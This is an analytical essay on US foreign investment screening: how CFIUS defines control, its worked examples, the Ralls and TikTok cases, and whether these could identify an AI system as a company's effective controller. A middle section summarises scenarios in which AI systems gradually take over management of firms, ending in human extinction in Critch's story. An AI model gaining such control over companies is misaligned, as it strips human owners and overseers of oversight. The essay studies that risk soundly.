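# Foreign investment screening as a precedent for attributing control of a company to an AI system

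## What investment screening is and why it asks who controls a company

Investment screening is government review of foreign investments for risks to national security or public order. A foreign company that wants to buy a maker of missile parts, a port or a large store of medical records may first need approval from the host country's government, which can refuse or attach conditions. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it, and its eight other members include the Attorney General and the Secretaries of Defense, State and Commerce.

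The officials who run these reviews ask who controls a company as well as who owns its shares. Control means the power to decide the company's important matters, by whatever means and whether or not anyone uses it. A foreign investor can have that power while owning very little of the company, or lack it despite owning a great deal.

### What a government fears from a foreign owner

CFIUS has published a "risk matrix", a table of the dangers its staff find most often. *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance*, by the lawyers Tuesley, Skerry and colleagues (2026), gives the publication date as July 29, 2026. Several of the eight categories concern sabotage. A hostile owner might disrupt a power network, plant a weakness in software, or let the quality of a component decline when the armed forces depend on it. Others concern the transfer of sensitive technology or personal data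 to a foreign government, even by accident. The matrix also covers loss of supply, since an owner could cut or change deliveries to the government, now or some years later. Finally, it covers property close to sensitive government sites, which a foreign owner could use for spying.

For each category, the committee's staff assess threat, vulnerability and consequence. CFIUS defines the threat as a function of the "intent and capability of a foreign person" to impair national security. The vulnerability lies in the American business and is much the same whoever buys it. The consequence is what could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited the vulnerability. A factory that makes radar chips, for example, is equally vulnerable under a Canadian or a Chinese owner, but the committee might judge the threat from each very differently.

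Control matters in investment screening because it affects how much harm an investor could do through the company. An investor with bad intentions who can neither give orders nor see the company's designs cannot do much, while one who can replace the chief executive has many more options.

### How a review runs

The parties to a deal normally start the process. Filing is usually voluntary, but it is mandatory for certain deals involving critical technologies and for those in which a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in certain sensitive businesses. According to CFIUS, the parties can file a short declaration, which the committee assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which opens a review of up to 45 days. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat, and the parties have three business days to answer each follow-up question unless the staff allow more time.

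If concerns remain, the committee can open an investigation lasting up to 45 more days, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. It can then refer the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide. The whole process should take up to 105 days without the extension, but in practice it can take much longer. Parties running out of time can ask to withdraw their notice and file again, which the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) describes as a regular phenomenon.

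According to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025*, the committee cleared 67 percent of distinct transactions that year in the first stage. Clearance gives the parties a "safe harbor", meaning the committee can reopen the deal only in limited circumstances.

Where the committee finds a risk that other laws do not adequately address, it can negotiate or impose conditions, known as mitigation, that let an investment stand while limiting what the investor can do or see. The sample measures in the risk matrix include a requirement to keep supplying a product for a set period, periodic reviews of source code, barriers between the foreign parent and protected technology, and outside monitors. CFIUS requires these conditions to be verifiable and enforceable.

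Only the President can prohibit a transaction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the President must first find that there is credible evidence that the foreign person might act in a way that threatens to impair national security, and that no other law is adequate to deal with the danger. If the purchase has already gone through, the President can order the buyer to sell. George H. W. Bush did this in 1990, when he made a Chinese state aerospace company give up MAMCO, an American manufacturer of aircraft parts. Presidents have prohibited eleven transactions, though two of those orders were never enforced.

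A non-notified transaction is a deal that the parties did not file with the authority. The authority must find such deals itself, but it can open a review at any time.

The law also bars the committee, with narrow exceptions, from publishing what parties file, and the committee will not normally confirm that a filing exists. Outsiders therefore learn how it attributes control mostly from the regulations, the worked examples in them, and the few disputes that become public. Anyone using screening as a precedent will find many rules but few reasoned decisions.

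### Ownership and control

Imagine a company that makes valves for submarines. A pension fund owns 70 percent of the shares, but its shares carry no votes. The founders own 21 percent, and a foreign investor owns 9 percent. Under a contract between the shareholders, the company may not adopt a budget, appoint a chief executive or sell a factory without the foreign investor's consent.

The pension fund can only collect dividends, although the share register makes it look like the dominant owner. The foreign investor's veto does not let it order the company to do anything in particular, but because it can reject every budget and every candidate for chief executive, it can usually hold out for ones that suit it. With 9 percent of the shares, it may well decide more than the other shareholders together, so an official worried about submarine valves would want to read the contract before the share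 register.

Lawyers sometimes call whoever holds power over a company in fact its effective controller, regardless of who is listed on the share register. Companies separate votes from shares in many ways. *A Controlling Interest* (Pandya, 2026), a comparison of eleven jurisdictions, recounts that France passed a law in 2014 giving double votes to shares held for at least two years, in response to the takeover of the French steelmaker Arcelor by the Indian group Mittal. A recent investor can therefore hold as many shares as a long-standing one but have only half as many votes.

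Governments also separate ownership from control on purpose. Some American defense contractors have foreign owners, and Pandya describes an arrangement under which such owners keep their investment but give up their voting rights to "proxy holders", American citizens with security clearances, who make the decisions. Pandya argues more broadly that officials look to the same sources of control when deciding whether a screening law covers a deal and when setting conditions on it. For example, a right to appoint directors can bring a deal under the law, and a requirement about who sits on the board can resolve the concern. If that is right, screening authorities have had to develop a fairly practical idea of where power in a company lies, because their remedies would fail without one.

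### How the American law grew

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS on May 7, 1975, by *Executive Order 11858* (1975). Oil-exporting countries were rapidly buying American securities, and some people suspected their motives were political. According to a Treasury memorandum quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2018), the administration created the committee to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions" on foreign investment. The early committee could monitor deals but not block them.

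Congress first authorized the President to suspend or prohibit a transaction in 1988, through the Exon-Florio amendment, according to CFIUS's *Laws and Guidance*. The concern at the time was Japanese purchases of defense-related firms. The committee still rested on executive orders until Congress gave it statutory authority in the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007. That law followed a controversy over a United Arab Emirates company's proposal to buy commercial operations at six American ports.

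The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) extended review to some investors who do not control the company. Such an investor may still be able to copy the company's technology after seeing its technical files. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), the rule that put much of the act into effect, kept the existing control test and added certain non-controlling investments in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The rule covers these investments if they give the investor specified access to information, certain rights, or some involvement in substantive decisions. FIRRMA also covered some real estate purchases and any arrangement that the parties designed to evade review.

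Some commenters on the draft rule complained that the threshold for control was already too low and would deter investment. The Treasury left the definition unchanged, partly because Congress had not instructed it to narrow the test.

Congress has tended to act after one or more worrying deals exposed a limit in the existing law, and it has not closed every gap. In 2022 the Treasury concluded that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over a Chinese firm's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota. The Treasury has since added more bases to the list that the real estate rules protect.

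### How widely other states have followed

The *World Investment Report 2026*, from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, counts 52 economies with a screening regime, up from 21 in 2016. Ireland, Greece, Switzerland and Albania were among the states whose regimes were new or came into force in 2025. Brazil is the only one of the eleven jurisdictions in Pandya's comparison without a significant screening regime.

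Refusals are rare. UNCTAD found 60 among 9,503 screened projects, and Moldova alone accounts for 50 of the 60 in its country table. Authorities more often impose conditions, especially after an in-depth review. The refusal rate probably understates the effect of these laws because, as UNCTAD points out, some investors may never try to invest. But the low rate suggests that screening authorities put much more effort into working out what an investor could do, and limiting it, than into keeping investors out.

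### Companies that an AI system directs

This body of law is relevant to AI because of a worry about who would run factories and supply chains if companies automated their management. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, gives one of the fuller accounts of this worry. In Critch's story of a "production web", which ends in human extinction, technology firms sell software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff, and companies that refuse to use it start to fall behind. The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they negotiate faster. Within a few years most of them have no human workers, and their boards cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

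The events in the story could happen without anyone selling a share. The companies still have boards, and presumably shareholders, and a regulator who checked the register on the last day would find much the same entries as on the first.

Other writers have taken up the same idea. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates it with a supply-chain company where an automated system places hundreds of orders while human managers are still checking the first batch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how small decisions that each save time or money gradually add up, "leaving effective control in the hands of AIs".

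These scenarios are open to doubt. An AI system that faithfully served its shareholders could presumably explain the company's position to the board and do as the board asked. Critch's essay argues that competition rules this out, since a company that waits for its directors falls behind one that does not, but it does not show how far behind. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) is more conditional. It argues that most or all managerial discretion could pass to a machine once production and distribution run autonomously, but that human boards stay essential as long as people remain competitive at some tasks, including monitoring. The legal puzzle would arise even with a well-behaved system.

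An AI-directed firm is a company in which an AI system makes the important decisions in practice, whoever owns the shares. These are decisions on the scale of closing a plant, dropping a supplier or replacing the management, so using warehouse robots or scheduling software does not make a company AI-directed. Taking an AI system's advice does not either, if people weigh the advice and sometimes reject it. A human signature does not settle whether a company is AI-directed. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, allows only natural persons to be directors, so a company's documents would list human directors even if they approved whatever the system proposed and had no means of judging it.

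In an intermediate case, the directors could switch the system off tomorrow but never do. Control includes power that nobody uses, and on that view the directors still have control, even if the system has made every important decision for years. It is much harder to say whether a power still counts when its holders could not use it without wrecking the company.

Screening law is a natural place to look for help with such cases because its officials already have to look past formal ownership. The more familiar way to do this is to find the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns, controls or benefits from a company. That search follows the shares through holding companies until it reaches a person, so it could never identify an AI system. Officials investigating control start from the company's decisions and ask who can make them. A screening authority can also act before any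 damage occurs, on the basis of what an investor might do, whereas the courts in Critch's story are of little use because the companies sell good products cheaply and nobody can show harm.

Investment screening is far from a perfect precedent for AI control, because CFIUS looks for a foreign person with intent and capability and normally needs a transaction to review. An AI-directed firm might have only domestic shareholders, and its managers might have handed over their decisions gradually, without any deal. The precedent therefore raises the questions of whether officials' methods for finding a company's effective controller could identify an AI system as that controller, and what a government could lawfully do with such a finding if no foreign investor was behind the system.

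## How American law defines control

The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 left "control" undefined and required CFIUS to define it by regulation. That definition is now in section 800.208 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In 2018 Congress put the core of the definition into the statute, subject to the committee's regulations, so the details still come from section 800.208. The current text is in the regulations' online edition, the eCFR, under *§ 800.208 Control*. The Treasury Department's *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (2008) contained nearly the same definition and explained the reasons for it.

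CFIUS can review a deal on grounds of control if the deal is a transaction that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Control is the hardest of these terms to define, and it is also part of the definition of a foreign person.

### The power, the means and the matters

Under the regulation, control is the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting an entity. The power can be "direct or indirect, whether or not exercised". An investor has indirect power if it acts through another party, such as a subsidiary that holds the shares.

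The words "whether or not exercised" mean that officials count what an investor could do as well as what it has done. In one example from the Treasury Department's 2020 rule, a foreign company buys all the shares of an American company and plans to keep its existing directors, all of them Americans. CFIUS can still review the purchase, because the buyer could replace the directors whenever it liked. In another example, a foreign company buys half the votes in a business whose important decisions need more than half, and promises by contract not to vote for ten years. CFIUS can review that purchase too, presumably because the buyer could block any important decision after the ten years, though the Treasury does not explain why.

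The regulation lists the means by which an investor might hold such power. The first is a majority of the votes or a "dominant minority" of them. An investor with 30 percent might dominate a company if thousands of small shareholders owned the rest and few of them voted. Seats on the board count, as does proxy voting, in which shareholders let someone else cast their votes. A special share, such as a government's golden share, may carry rights that ordinary shares lack. Contracts can also confer control, as can "formal or informal arrangements to act in concert", meaning coordination between investors who appear to be separate. The list ends with "other means", which allows the committee to find control in a source of power that nobody anticipated, perhaps including software.

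The regulation then names ten matters that are important enough to count:

1. selling, leasing, mortgaging or otherwise transferring any of the company's principal assets, including intangible ones such as patents;
2. reorganizing, merging or dissolving the company;
3. closing, moving or substantially altering its production, operations or research facilities;
4. making major expenditures or investments, issuing shares or debt, paying dividends, or approving the operating budget;
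5. choosing new lines of business;
6. entering into, ending or failing to fulfill significant contracts;
7. setting the company's policies for handling confidential technical, financial or other proprietary information;
8. appointing or dismissing officers and senior managers;
9. appointing or dismissing employees who have access to sensitive technology or classified government information;
10. amending the company's founding documents on any of these subjects.

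This list is also open-ended, since the regulation extends to "similarly important matters". Most of the ten items are decisions that any corporate lawyer would consider major. The items about confidential information and about staff with access to sensitive technology are less usual and make sense mainly as security concerns. On the wording alone, an investor with no say over budget or strategy could still have control if it decided who worked in a laboratory that handled classified research.

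### What a minority investor can have without control

People who buy a small stake in a company usually ask for a few vetoes, because the majority could otherwise empty the company at their expense. If every veto counted as control, the committee would have jurisdiction over a great many ordinary investments. The regulation therefore names six protections that do not in themselves confer control. A minority investor may:

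- block the sale or pledge of all or substantially all of the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy or liquidation;
- block contracts between the company and its majority investors or their affiliates;
- stop the company from guaranteeing those investors' obligations;
- buy more shares when the company issues new ones, so as to keep its percentage;
- block changes to the existing rights of its own class of shares;
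- block amendments to the company's founding documents on any of these points.

All six protections help an investor preserve the value of its investment without helping it run the business. The boundary can be narrow. A veto over the sale of substantially all the assets is one of the six, while power over the sale of a single principal asset is on the list of important matters. The committee considers any other protection case by case.

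### The regulation's worked examples

In one of the regulation's eight examples, a foreign private equity fund (a firm that buys stakes in companies and manages them for a time) acquires 7 percent of an American company's voting shares and the right to terminate the company's significant contracts. Under the definition, the fund controls the company despite its small share of the votes, because power over one important matter is enough.

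The result is the same for a foreign company that buys 9 percent and obtains vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. The veto over dismissals lets the investor protect an executive whom everyone else wants to remove, which gives executives good reason to keep the investor happy.

A larger stake can carry less power. In another example, a foreign company buys 13 percent of a company and can appoint one of its seven directors, but its only other rights are protections from the safe list. Assuming there are no other relevant facts, it does not control the company, since one director in seven cannot decide anything alone. An investor with 20 percent also lacks control if it has signed an irrevocable agreement that completely prevents it from controlling the company, even if it keeps two of the listed protections. It seems important that the agreement is irrevocable,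 because a promise not to vote for ten years was not enough to take a deal outside the committee's jurisdiction.

In two of the examples, an American investor owns half the votes in a company and five unrelated foreign investors own 10 percent each. In the first, the five financed their investment jointly and vote as a single block, so they have an informal arrangement to act in concert and together control the company. In the second, they have no such arrangement or commitment and do not control it. Because the shareholdings are identical, an official could not tell the two cases apart from the share register and would need evidence about how the investors behave toward one another.

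The examples don't cover a harder case, in which the five investors always vote the same way because they want the same things, though they never agreed to. Where a foreign state may be involved, the regulation lets officials consider whether the investors are related, whether they are agencies of the same state, and whether governments within that state control them. Those ties might justify treating several holdings as one even if nobody can find an agreement.

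The example with the widest gap between ownership and control is an investment partnership. Two limited partners supply most of the money and hold 49 percent each. A general partner holds the remaining 2 percent and has sole authority over all important matters, so the general partner alone controls the partnership and the fund it operates.

The regulation then changes one fact, so that each limited partner can veto major investments and choose who represents the fund on the boards of the companies it invests in. All three partners now have control. Control under American law can therefore belong to several parties at once, so an official who has found one controller still has to check for others. The Treasury Department applies the same reasoning to a joint venture with two equal owners. Both control it because each can veto important decisions.

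These examples have limited legal weight. The regulations describe them as informational, so they cannot change the meaning of the definition. Several also apply only when there are no other relevant facts, and a real deal nearly always has some.

### The buyer must be a foreign person

The regulations define a person as any individual or entity. An entity can be a corporation, partnership, trust, association, branch, group or other organization, or a government. It can also be a set of assets that one of these bodies operates as a business in a particular location or for particular products.

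A foreign national is any individual who is not a U.S. national. A foreign entity is an organization formed under foreign law that either has its principal place of business outside the United States or has its shares traded mainly on foreign exchanges. An organization that meets this definition is still not a foreign entity if it can demonstrate that U.S. nationals ultimately own a majority of its equity. An organization's principal place of business is generally where its management directs, controls or coordinates its activities.

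The term "foreign person" includes all foreign nationals, foreign governments and foreign entities, as well as any entity that one of them controls or could control. Such an entity is itself a foreign person, so the status passes down through any number of holding companies. Each of these definitions leads back to a human being, a government or an organization, so they would be awkward to apply if an AI system had control.

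The Treasury's examples also show that a foreigner can control a company that Americans mostly own. Suppose a company is organized and based abroad. U.S. nationals ultimately own 55 percent of it, and numerous unrelated foreign investors own the rest. None of the foreign investors controls the company, and they have no arrangement to act in concert. This company is not a foreign person. But if one of those investors is a foreign national who controls the company, it is a foreign person, even though Americans still own most of it.

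In another example, a company is organized under foreign law and does business only outside the United States. The law that established it gives the foreign state the right to appoint its board members. That right is enough to establish that the state controls the company, without any information about who owns the shares, so the company is a foreign person.

In many cases, officials apply the control test twice, first to whether foreigners control the buyer and then to whether the buyer would control the American business.

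### Ralls Corporation and the Oregon wind farms

A company under foreign control is a foreign person even if it is incorporated in the United States. Ralls Corporation was a Delaware company, but its two owners were Chinese citizens and executives of the Sany Group, a Chinese manufacturer. In March 2012 Ralls bought four small American companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, where it intended to install Sany's turbines. The sites were in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. Ralls notified CFIUS only after completing the purchase.

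CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building, and in September 2012 President Barack Obama ordered it to give up the wind farm companies. According to Pandya, presidents had blocked or unwound only one deal before then, the purchase of MAMCO in 1990. Ralls's incorporation in Delaware made no difference, because the Treasury Department's 2008 definition of a foreign person, then in force, included any entity that a foreign national controlled.

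Ralls sued. A statute bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to prohibit a transaction or his findings about the danger. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit held that it could still review the procedure. Ralls had acquired property under state law when it completed the purchase, and the Constitution forbids the federal government from taking property without due process of law.

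The court held that the government had to inform Ralls of the official action, give it access to the unclassified evidence behind the decision, and let it rebut that evidence. Ralls had presented its case to CFIUS but had never seen the evidence against it, so it could not respond. The government did not have to disclose classified information. The court sent the case back to the lower court, and the parties settled in 2015.

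The ruling let buyers contest the facts, presumably including who controls them, but it did not let them have a court independently assess the danger to national security. Pandya still describes CFIUS as largely insulated from judicial review. Ralls had also already completed its purchase. A buyer that files before closing might find it harder to show that the government has taken its property.

### There must also be a transaction

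Foreign control gives the committee jurisdiction only when the foreign person gains that control through a transaction, such as buying an ownership interest, merging with a company, forming a joint venture or obtaining proxies from shareholders. Converting a financial instrument into shares can also count as a transaction.

The definition covers some arrangements in which nobody buys shares. The Treasury Department includes long-term leases and concessions under which the lessee "makes substantially all business decisions" about operating the leased business, as if it were the owner. This part of the American rules comes closest to treating the management of a business, without ownership, as an acquisition.

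The provision is narrow, however. In the Treasury's example, a foreign company signs an agreement to operate an American toll road business for 99 years. The American owner must still perform safety and security functions and monitor whether the operator meets its obligations. If the operator breaches them, the owner can end the agreement or impose other penalties. Assuming no other relevant facts, this does not count as a transaction. A long-term operator apparently does not acquire a business if the owner supervises the operator and can remove it for breaching its obligations.

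CFIUS can also review a change in an existing investor's rights, even if the investor buys no more shares. For example, a foreign company might own a non-controlling 10 percent of an American business, which later lets it appoint the chief executive and the chief technical officer. CFIUS can also review a deal designed to evade the law. In the Treasury's example, a foreign company seeking to evade the law gives money to an American citizen, who buys all the shares of an American business on the company's behalf under an informal arrangement.

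Many commercial relationships remain outside the control rules. A foreign company that builds a new plant from scratch, hiring its own staff and buying its own equipment, has not acquired an American business. Buying proprietary software does not count as acquiring a business either, unless the buyer also gets the customer lists, branding, trademarks and internet presence that go with it. The rules also don't cover a foreign company that contracts to buy the annual production of an American maker of armored personnel carriers, or licenses the technology to make them. A customer that buys a factory's whole output might have a good deal of influence over it, but the Treasury Department made clear in 2008 that influence short of control was not enough to bring a deal under the law.

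### Investments that need no control

FIRRMA changed that position in 2018 for certain businesses that deal in sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, which the regulations call TID businesses. The Treasury Department gave the name "covered investments" to the non-controlling stakes that the act brought under review. The investor must acquire an equity interest, but a very small one will do. The deal must also give the investor at least one of the following:

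- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place at its meetings, or the right to nominate someone to the board;
- involvement, other than by voting its shares, in substantive decisions about the company's sensitive data, critical technology or critical infrastructure.

The threshold for involvement is very low. The Treasury Department's definition includes consulting with a decisionmaker or giving advice, even if the decisionmaker is free to ignore it. Substantive decisions include those on pricing, supply arrangements, corporate strategy, research budgets and cybersecurity, but not strictly administrative ones. As with control, a right to be involved counts even if the investor never uses it.

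The examples show how the rule separates trivial rights from significant ones. In one, a foreign investor takes 4 percent of a company that services the control system of a large oil pipeline, and the deal gives it access to the system's source code, which counts as a significant right. In another, an investor takes 5 percent of a company developing a critical technology, and the company promises to tell it when a prototype is finished. That right is trivial because the notice contains no technical details.

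An investor with 4 percent of a company that operates a container terminal at a strategic seaport is involved in substantive decisions if it can approve or reject the terminal's customers, but not if its only special right is to claim certain tax credits.

The rules on covered investments have limits that the control rules lack. They apply only to TID businesses, whereas CFIUS can review a foreign takeover of any American business. They exempt some investors with close ties to allies the committee selects, initially Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The exemption does not apply when an investor acquires control. A covered investment also requires an equity interest, so an outside adviser who owns no part of the company has not made one, however closely the managers follow the advice.

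### The case for and against a fixed threshold

Businesses have long complained that the control test is hard to predict. CCBJ's *CFIUS Implements FINSA Amendments To Exon-Florio Foreign Investment Law* reports that when the Treasury requested comments in October 2007, several private-sector commenters asked for a clearer definition of control and more objective standards of review. Mondaq's *Exon Florio Alert Regulations Implementing FINSA Take Effect* describes control as one of the most controversial concepts in the 2008 rules and notes that companies still faced a "burden of uncertainty" because they had to assess it case by case.

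The complaint matters because most filings are voluntary. The parties have to judge whether an investor will have control, and if they are wrong, CFIUS can open a review after the deal has closed. A fixed threshold of, say, 25 percent of the votes would settle most cases quickly.

In 2008 the Treasury Department refused to set a fixed threshold for control, writing that its definition "eschews bright lines" and that neither shareholdings nor board seats are necessarily decisive. Officials instead consider how all the relevant factors together affect the investor's ability to decide important matters. The department also said that a national security regulation needs flexibility.

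The Treasury's treatment of small stakes helps explain why it has refused to define control by a numerical threshold. An investor with 10 percent or less of the votes does not have control if it holds them solely as a passive investment, which means that it has no controlling rights and no plan to seek control. But the Treasury has never exempted small stakes for their size alone. It gave the example of an investor who buys 9 percent and negotiates the right to make decisions on important matters. An exemption for everything up to 10 percent would cover that investor, and others would soon copy the arrangement. A numerical test would also treat each limited partner with 49 percent of a fund as a controller, even if the general partner made all the decisions.

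When commenters raised the subject again before the 2020 rule, the Treasury Department argued that keeping the existing test would itself provide certainty, because companies and their lawyers knew it well and the new law was already changing much else. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a familiar rule, but the rule still gives little certainty to an investor whose deal resembles none of the examples.

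The Treasury does use fixed numbers to decide who must file. Under the 2020 rule, for example, a foreign investor acquires a "substantial interest" in an American business at 25 percent of the votes, and a foreign government has one in the investor at 49 percent. If both conditions are met and the business is sensitive, the parties must file. An investor who stays just below 25 percent may avoid filing, but CFIUS can still review the deal if the investor gains control. The law uses a flexible test for control because a mistake there could leave the government unable to act, rather than merely without a filing.

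The flexible test leaves intermediate cases uncertain. In one of the Treasury's examples, a foreign company buys 5 percent of an American business and can appoint one of the business's eleven directors. The board seat means the investment is not passive, but the Treasury says that whether CFIUS can review it as a control transaction depends on whether the investor obtains control. Because the committee publishes almost none of its reasoning, a company in that position has few past cases to consult, and the surest way to find out is to file.

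## Control exercised through an algorithm in the TikTok case

ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, did not file with CFIUS when it bought Musical.ly in 2017. Musical.ly had an office in Shanghai, and its app for short lip-syncing videos had a large audience of American teenagers. ByteDance merged the app into its own video app, TikTok, in 2018, and CFIUS began reviewing the purchase in 2019.

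The dispute that followed was unusual because it was about software. Everyone agreed that ByteDance owned TikTok, but the American government worried about what ByteDance could do through the program that chooses which videos people see. The government later had to decide whether selling most of TikTok's American business would be enough if ByteDance kept that program.

### What ByteDance could do through the algorithm

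TikTok opens on a feed called the "For You" page. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a recommendation algorithm builds this feed from a user's behavior, such as which videos they watch and which accounts they follow. TikTok also promotes or demotes some videos for business reasons.

TikTok Inc., a California company, operated the app in the United States, but ByteDance owned the algorithm and developed and maintained it in China. Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist the government's intelligence work and to make sure the government can access private data the company holds.

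American officials feared that ByteDance might pass Americans' data to the Chinese government or adjust TikTok's feed to suit that government. An engineer could adjust the feed just by changing how much weight the system gave to certain subjects. This would shift millions of feeds slightly without anyone sending an order to the managers in California, who might never find out.

The government acknowledged in court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. Its argument concerned what China could make ByteDance do. CFIUS's definition of control similarly includes unused power.

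### The 2020 orders and Project Texas

President Trump issued two orders in August 2020. One used emergency economic powers to prohibit certain transactions with ByteDance, but federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect. The other followed from the CFIUS review and required ByteDance to give up any property "used to enable or support" TikTok's operation in the United States, along with any data obtained from American users. This covered much more than the shares of Musical.ly.

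ByteDance and TikTok challenged the divestiture order in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit. In February 2021 the court paused the case so that the Biden administration could review the matter and the parties could look for an alternative to a sale. The two sides spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement. TikTok called its plan Project Texas, after the home state of Oracle, the American cloud company that would do much of the work.

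Under the plan, ByteDance would keep its shares and its algorithm. A separate American subsidiary would manage American users' data and decide which videos broke the rules. Oracle would store the data, inspect the source code, and build the app from the inspected code. CFIUS calls this kind of arrangement mitigation, and this one relied heavily on someone being able to check the software.

Officials decided that the proposed agreement was not enough, and the parties never finalized it. One of the main objections was that nobody could verify ByteDance's compliance. In its court filings, the government said TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and cited Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. ByteDance's engineers would have kept changing the code during those years, so the review would have been out of date by the time it was finished. The government also argued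 that it lacked the resources to monitor such an agreement and did not trust ByteDance to comply without monitoring.

Reading the code would not have settled the matter even if Oracle had worked much faster. In a modern recommendation system, the code determines what information the system uses and what it learns to maximize, such as the time people spend watching. The system stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers, which reviewers cannot read like instructions. They would therefore also have to test how the system behaves. Even then, they might struggle to tell a slight, deliberate bias from an ordinary change in what people like to watch.

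TikTok replied that the government had abandoned a workable agreement. The draft was about 90 pages long and included a "shut-down option", which would have let the government suspend the app in the United States if the company broke certain obligations. TikTok said it had already spent more than $2 billion on the plan. It also pointed out that Oracle's American servers already held the recommendation engine and the data of American users.

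The shut-down option is a serious answer to the charge that ByteDance could ignore its promises, but it would deter only violations that someone was likely to detect, and the government argued that it could not detect them.

TikTok also told the court that a quick sale was impossible because a new team of engineers would need years to become familiar with the source code. Brendan Ballou, a lawyer who later sued over the joint venture, quotes this passage in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (2026). The argument probably helped the government, because if engineers working on the code every day would need years to understand it, outside inspectors presumably would too.

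### What the 2024 statute counts as control

Congress responded in April 2024 with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The act makes it unlawful to provide services that distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States. In practice it pressures app stores and hosting companies, which face penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user, or up to $850 billion for an app with 170 million users.

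The act names ByteDance and TikTok, so nobody had to prove that a foreign adversary controlled them before the prohibition applied. For other apps, the President must determine that the app presents a significant threat to national security, and a foreign adversary must control the company that operates it. The foreign adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as controlled by one of them if it meets any one of these tests:

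- **Domicile:** it is a foreign person that has its domicile, headquarters or principal place of business in one of those countries, or is organized under that country's laws.
- **A 20 percent stake:** foreign persons of that kind own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly.
- **Direction or control:** it is subject to the direction or control of such a foreign person, or of a company that meets the 20 percent test.

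The ownership test is a bright-line rule of the kind the Treasury Department refused to put into CFIUS's definition of control. The direction or control test is closer to CFIUS's approach. A company with no Chinese shareholders could meet that test if a Chinese company could tell it what to do.

An app can escape the prohibition through a "qualified divestiture". The President must determine that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app and that the sale rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls. The act counts "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" as such a relationship, along with any agreement to share data.

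Congress needed this additional condition because ByteDance could have sold every share in the American business, giving up its votes and profits, and still influenced the feed by maintaining the algorithm. FDD Action (2025), an advocacy group that wanted strict enforcement, summarized the act as requiring both a change of ownership and operational separation.

The act prohibits "any" cooperation on the algorithm, so the government does not have to work out which updates are harmless. Under Project Texas, ByteDance could have kept working on the algorithm as long as inspectors were satisfied with the results. The broader prohibition looks like a response to the verification problem, although it only works if someone enforces it.

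### The Supreme Court ruling

ByteDance, TikTok and a group of TikTok users argued that the act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The appeals court rejected the challenge in December 2024. In the main opinion, Judge Ginsburg accepted both of the government's reasons for the act, which were to stop China from collecting Americans' data and from secretly manipulating what they saw. Ginsburg and Srinivasan (2024) disagreed about how strictly to examine the act but reached the same result.

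The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act on January 17, 2025, two days before the prohibition was due to take effect. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They found that the act did not target any particular message and that protecting the data of 170 million users was a good enough reason for it. They stressed that their ruling was narrow.

The ruling is a weaker precedent on algorithms because the justices relied on the danger to data when they upheld the law, even though it bans cooperation on an algorithm. They did not decide whether the fear of a manipulated feed would have been enough to justify the law by itself. But they remarked that the challengers had found no case in which the court had treated a regulation of corporate control as a direct regulation of speech, which would help a government defend a similar law.

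### The American joint venture

The prohibition took effect on January 19, 2025, but the government did not enforce it. President Trump, who returned to office the next day, told the Justice Department not to act and issued five extensions, although the law allows only one, of up to 90 days. In September 2025 he approved the framework for a sale and determined that the sale would be a qualified divestiture once the parties signed the agreements to carry it out.

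The parties signed the deal in December 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and announced its completion on January 22, 2026. The new company is TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC. ByteDance holds 19.9 percent of it, according to *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*, a Reuters report in The Business Times from that week. Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15 percent. According to Leerssen's *Should Europe Replicate the US TikTok Deal?* (2026), affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold another 30.1 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for other investors.

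ByteDance's share is just below the 20 percent limit, but ByteDance and the affiliates of its investors together own half of the company. That does not mean ByteDance controls half the votes, and there is no public evidence that the affiliates have agreed to vote with it. An official looking for investors who act in concert would still want to ask whether the affiliates have agreed to do so, because firms with money in ByteDance have a reason to care about its interests.

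Mynavi News' *TikTok、米国事業の移管を完了* (2026) reports that the board has seven members, including Shou Chew, the chief executive of ByteDance's global TikTok business. ByteDance's formal position resembles that of the 13 percent investor in the Treasury's example, who did not have control. But ByteDance also owns the software that runs the joint venture's main product, and the investor in the example had no such leverage over the company.

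The companies have divided the work as follows:

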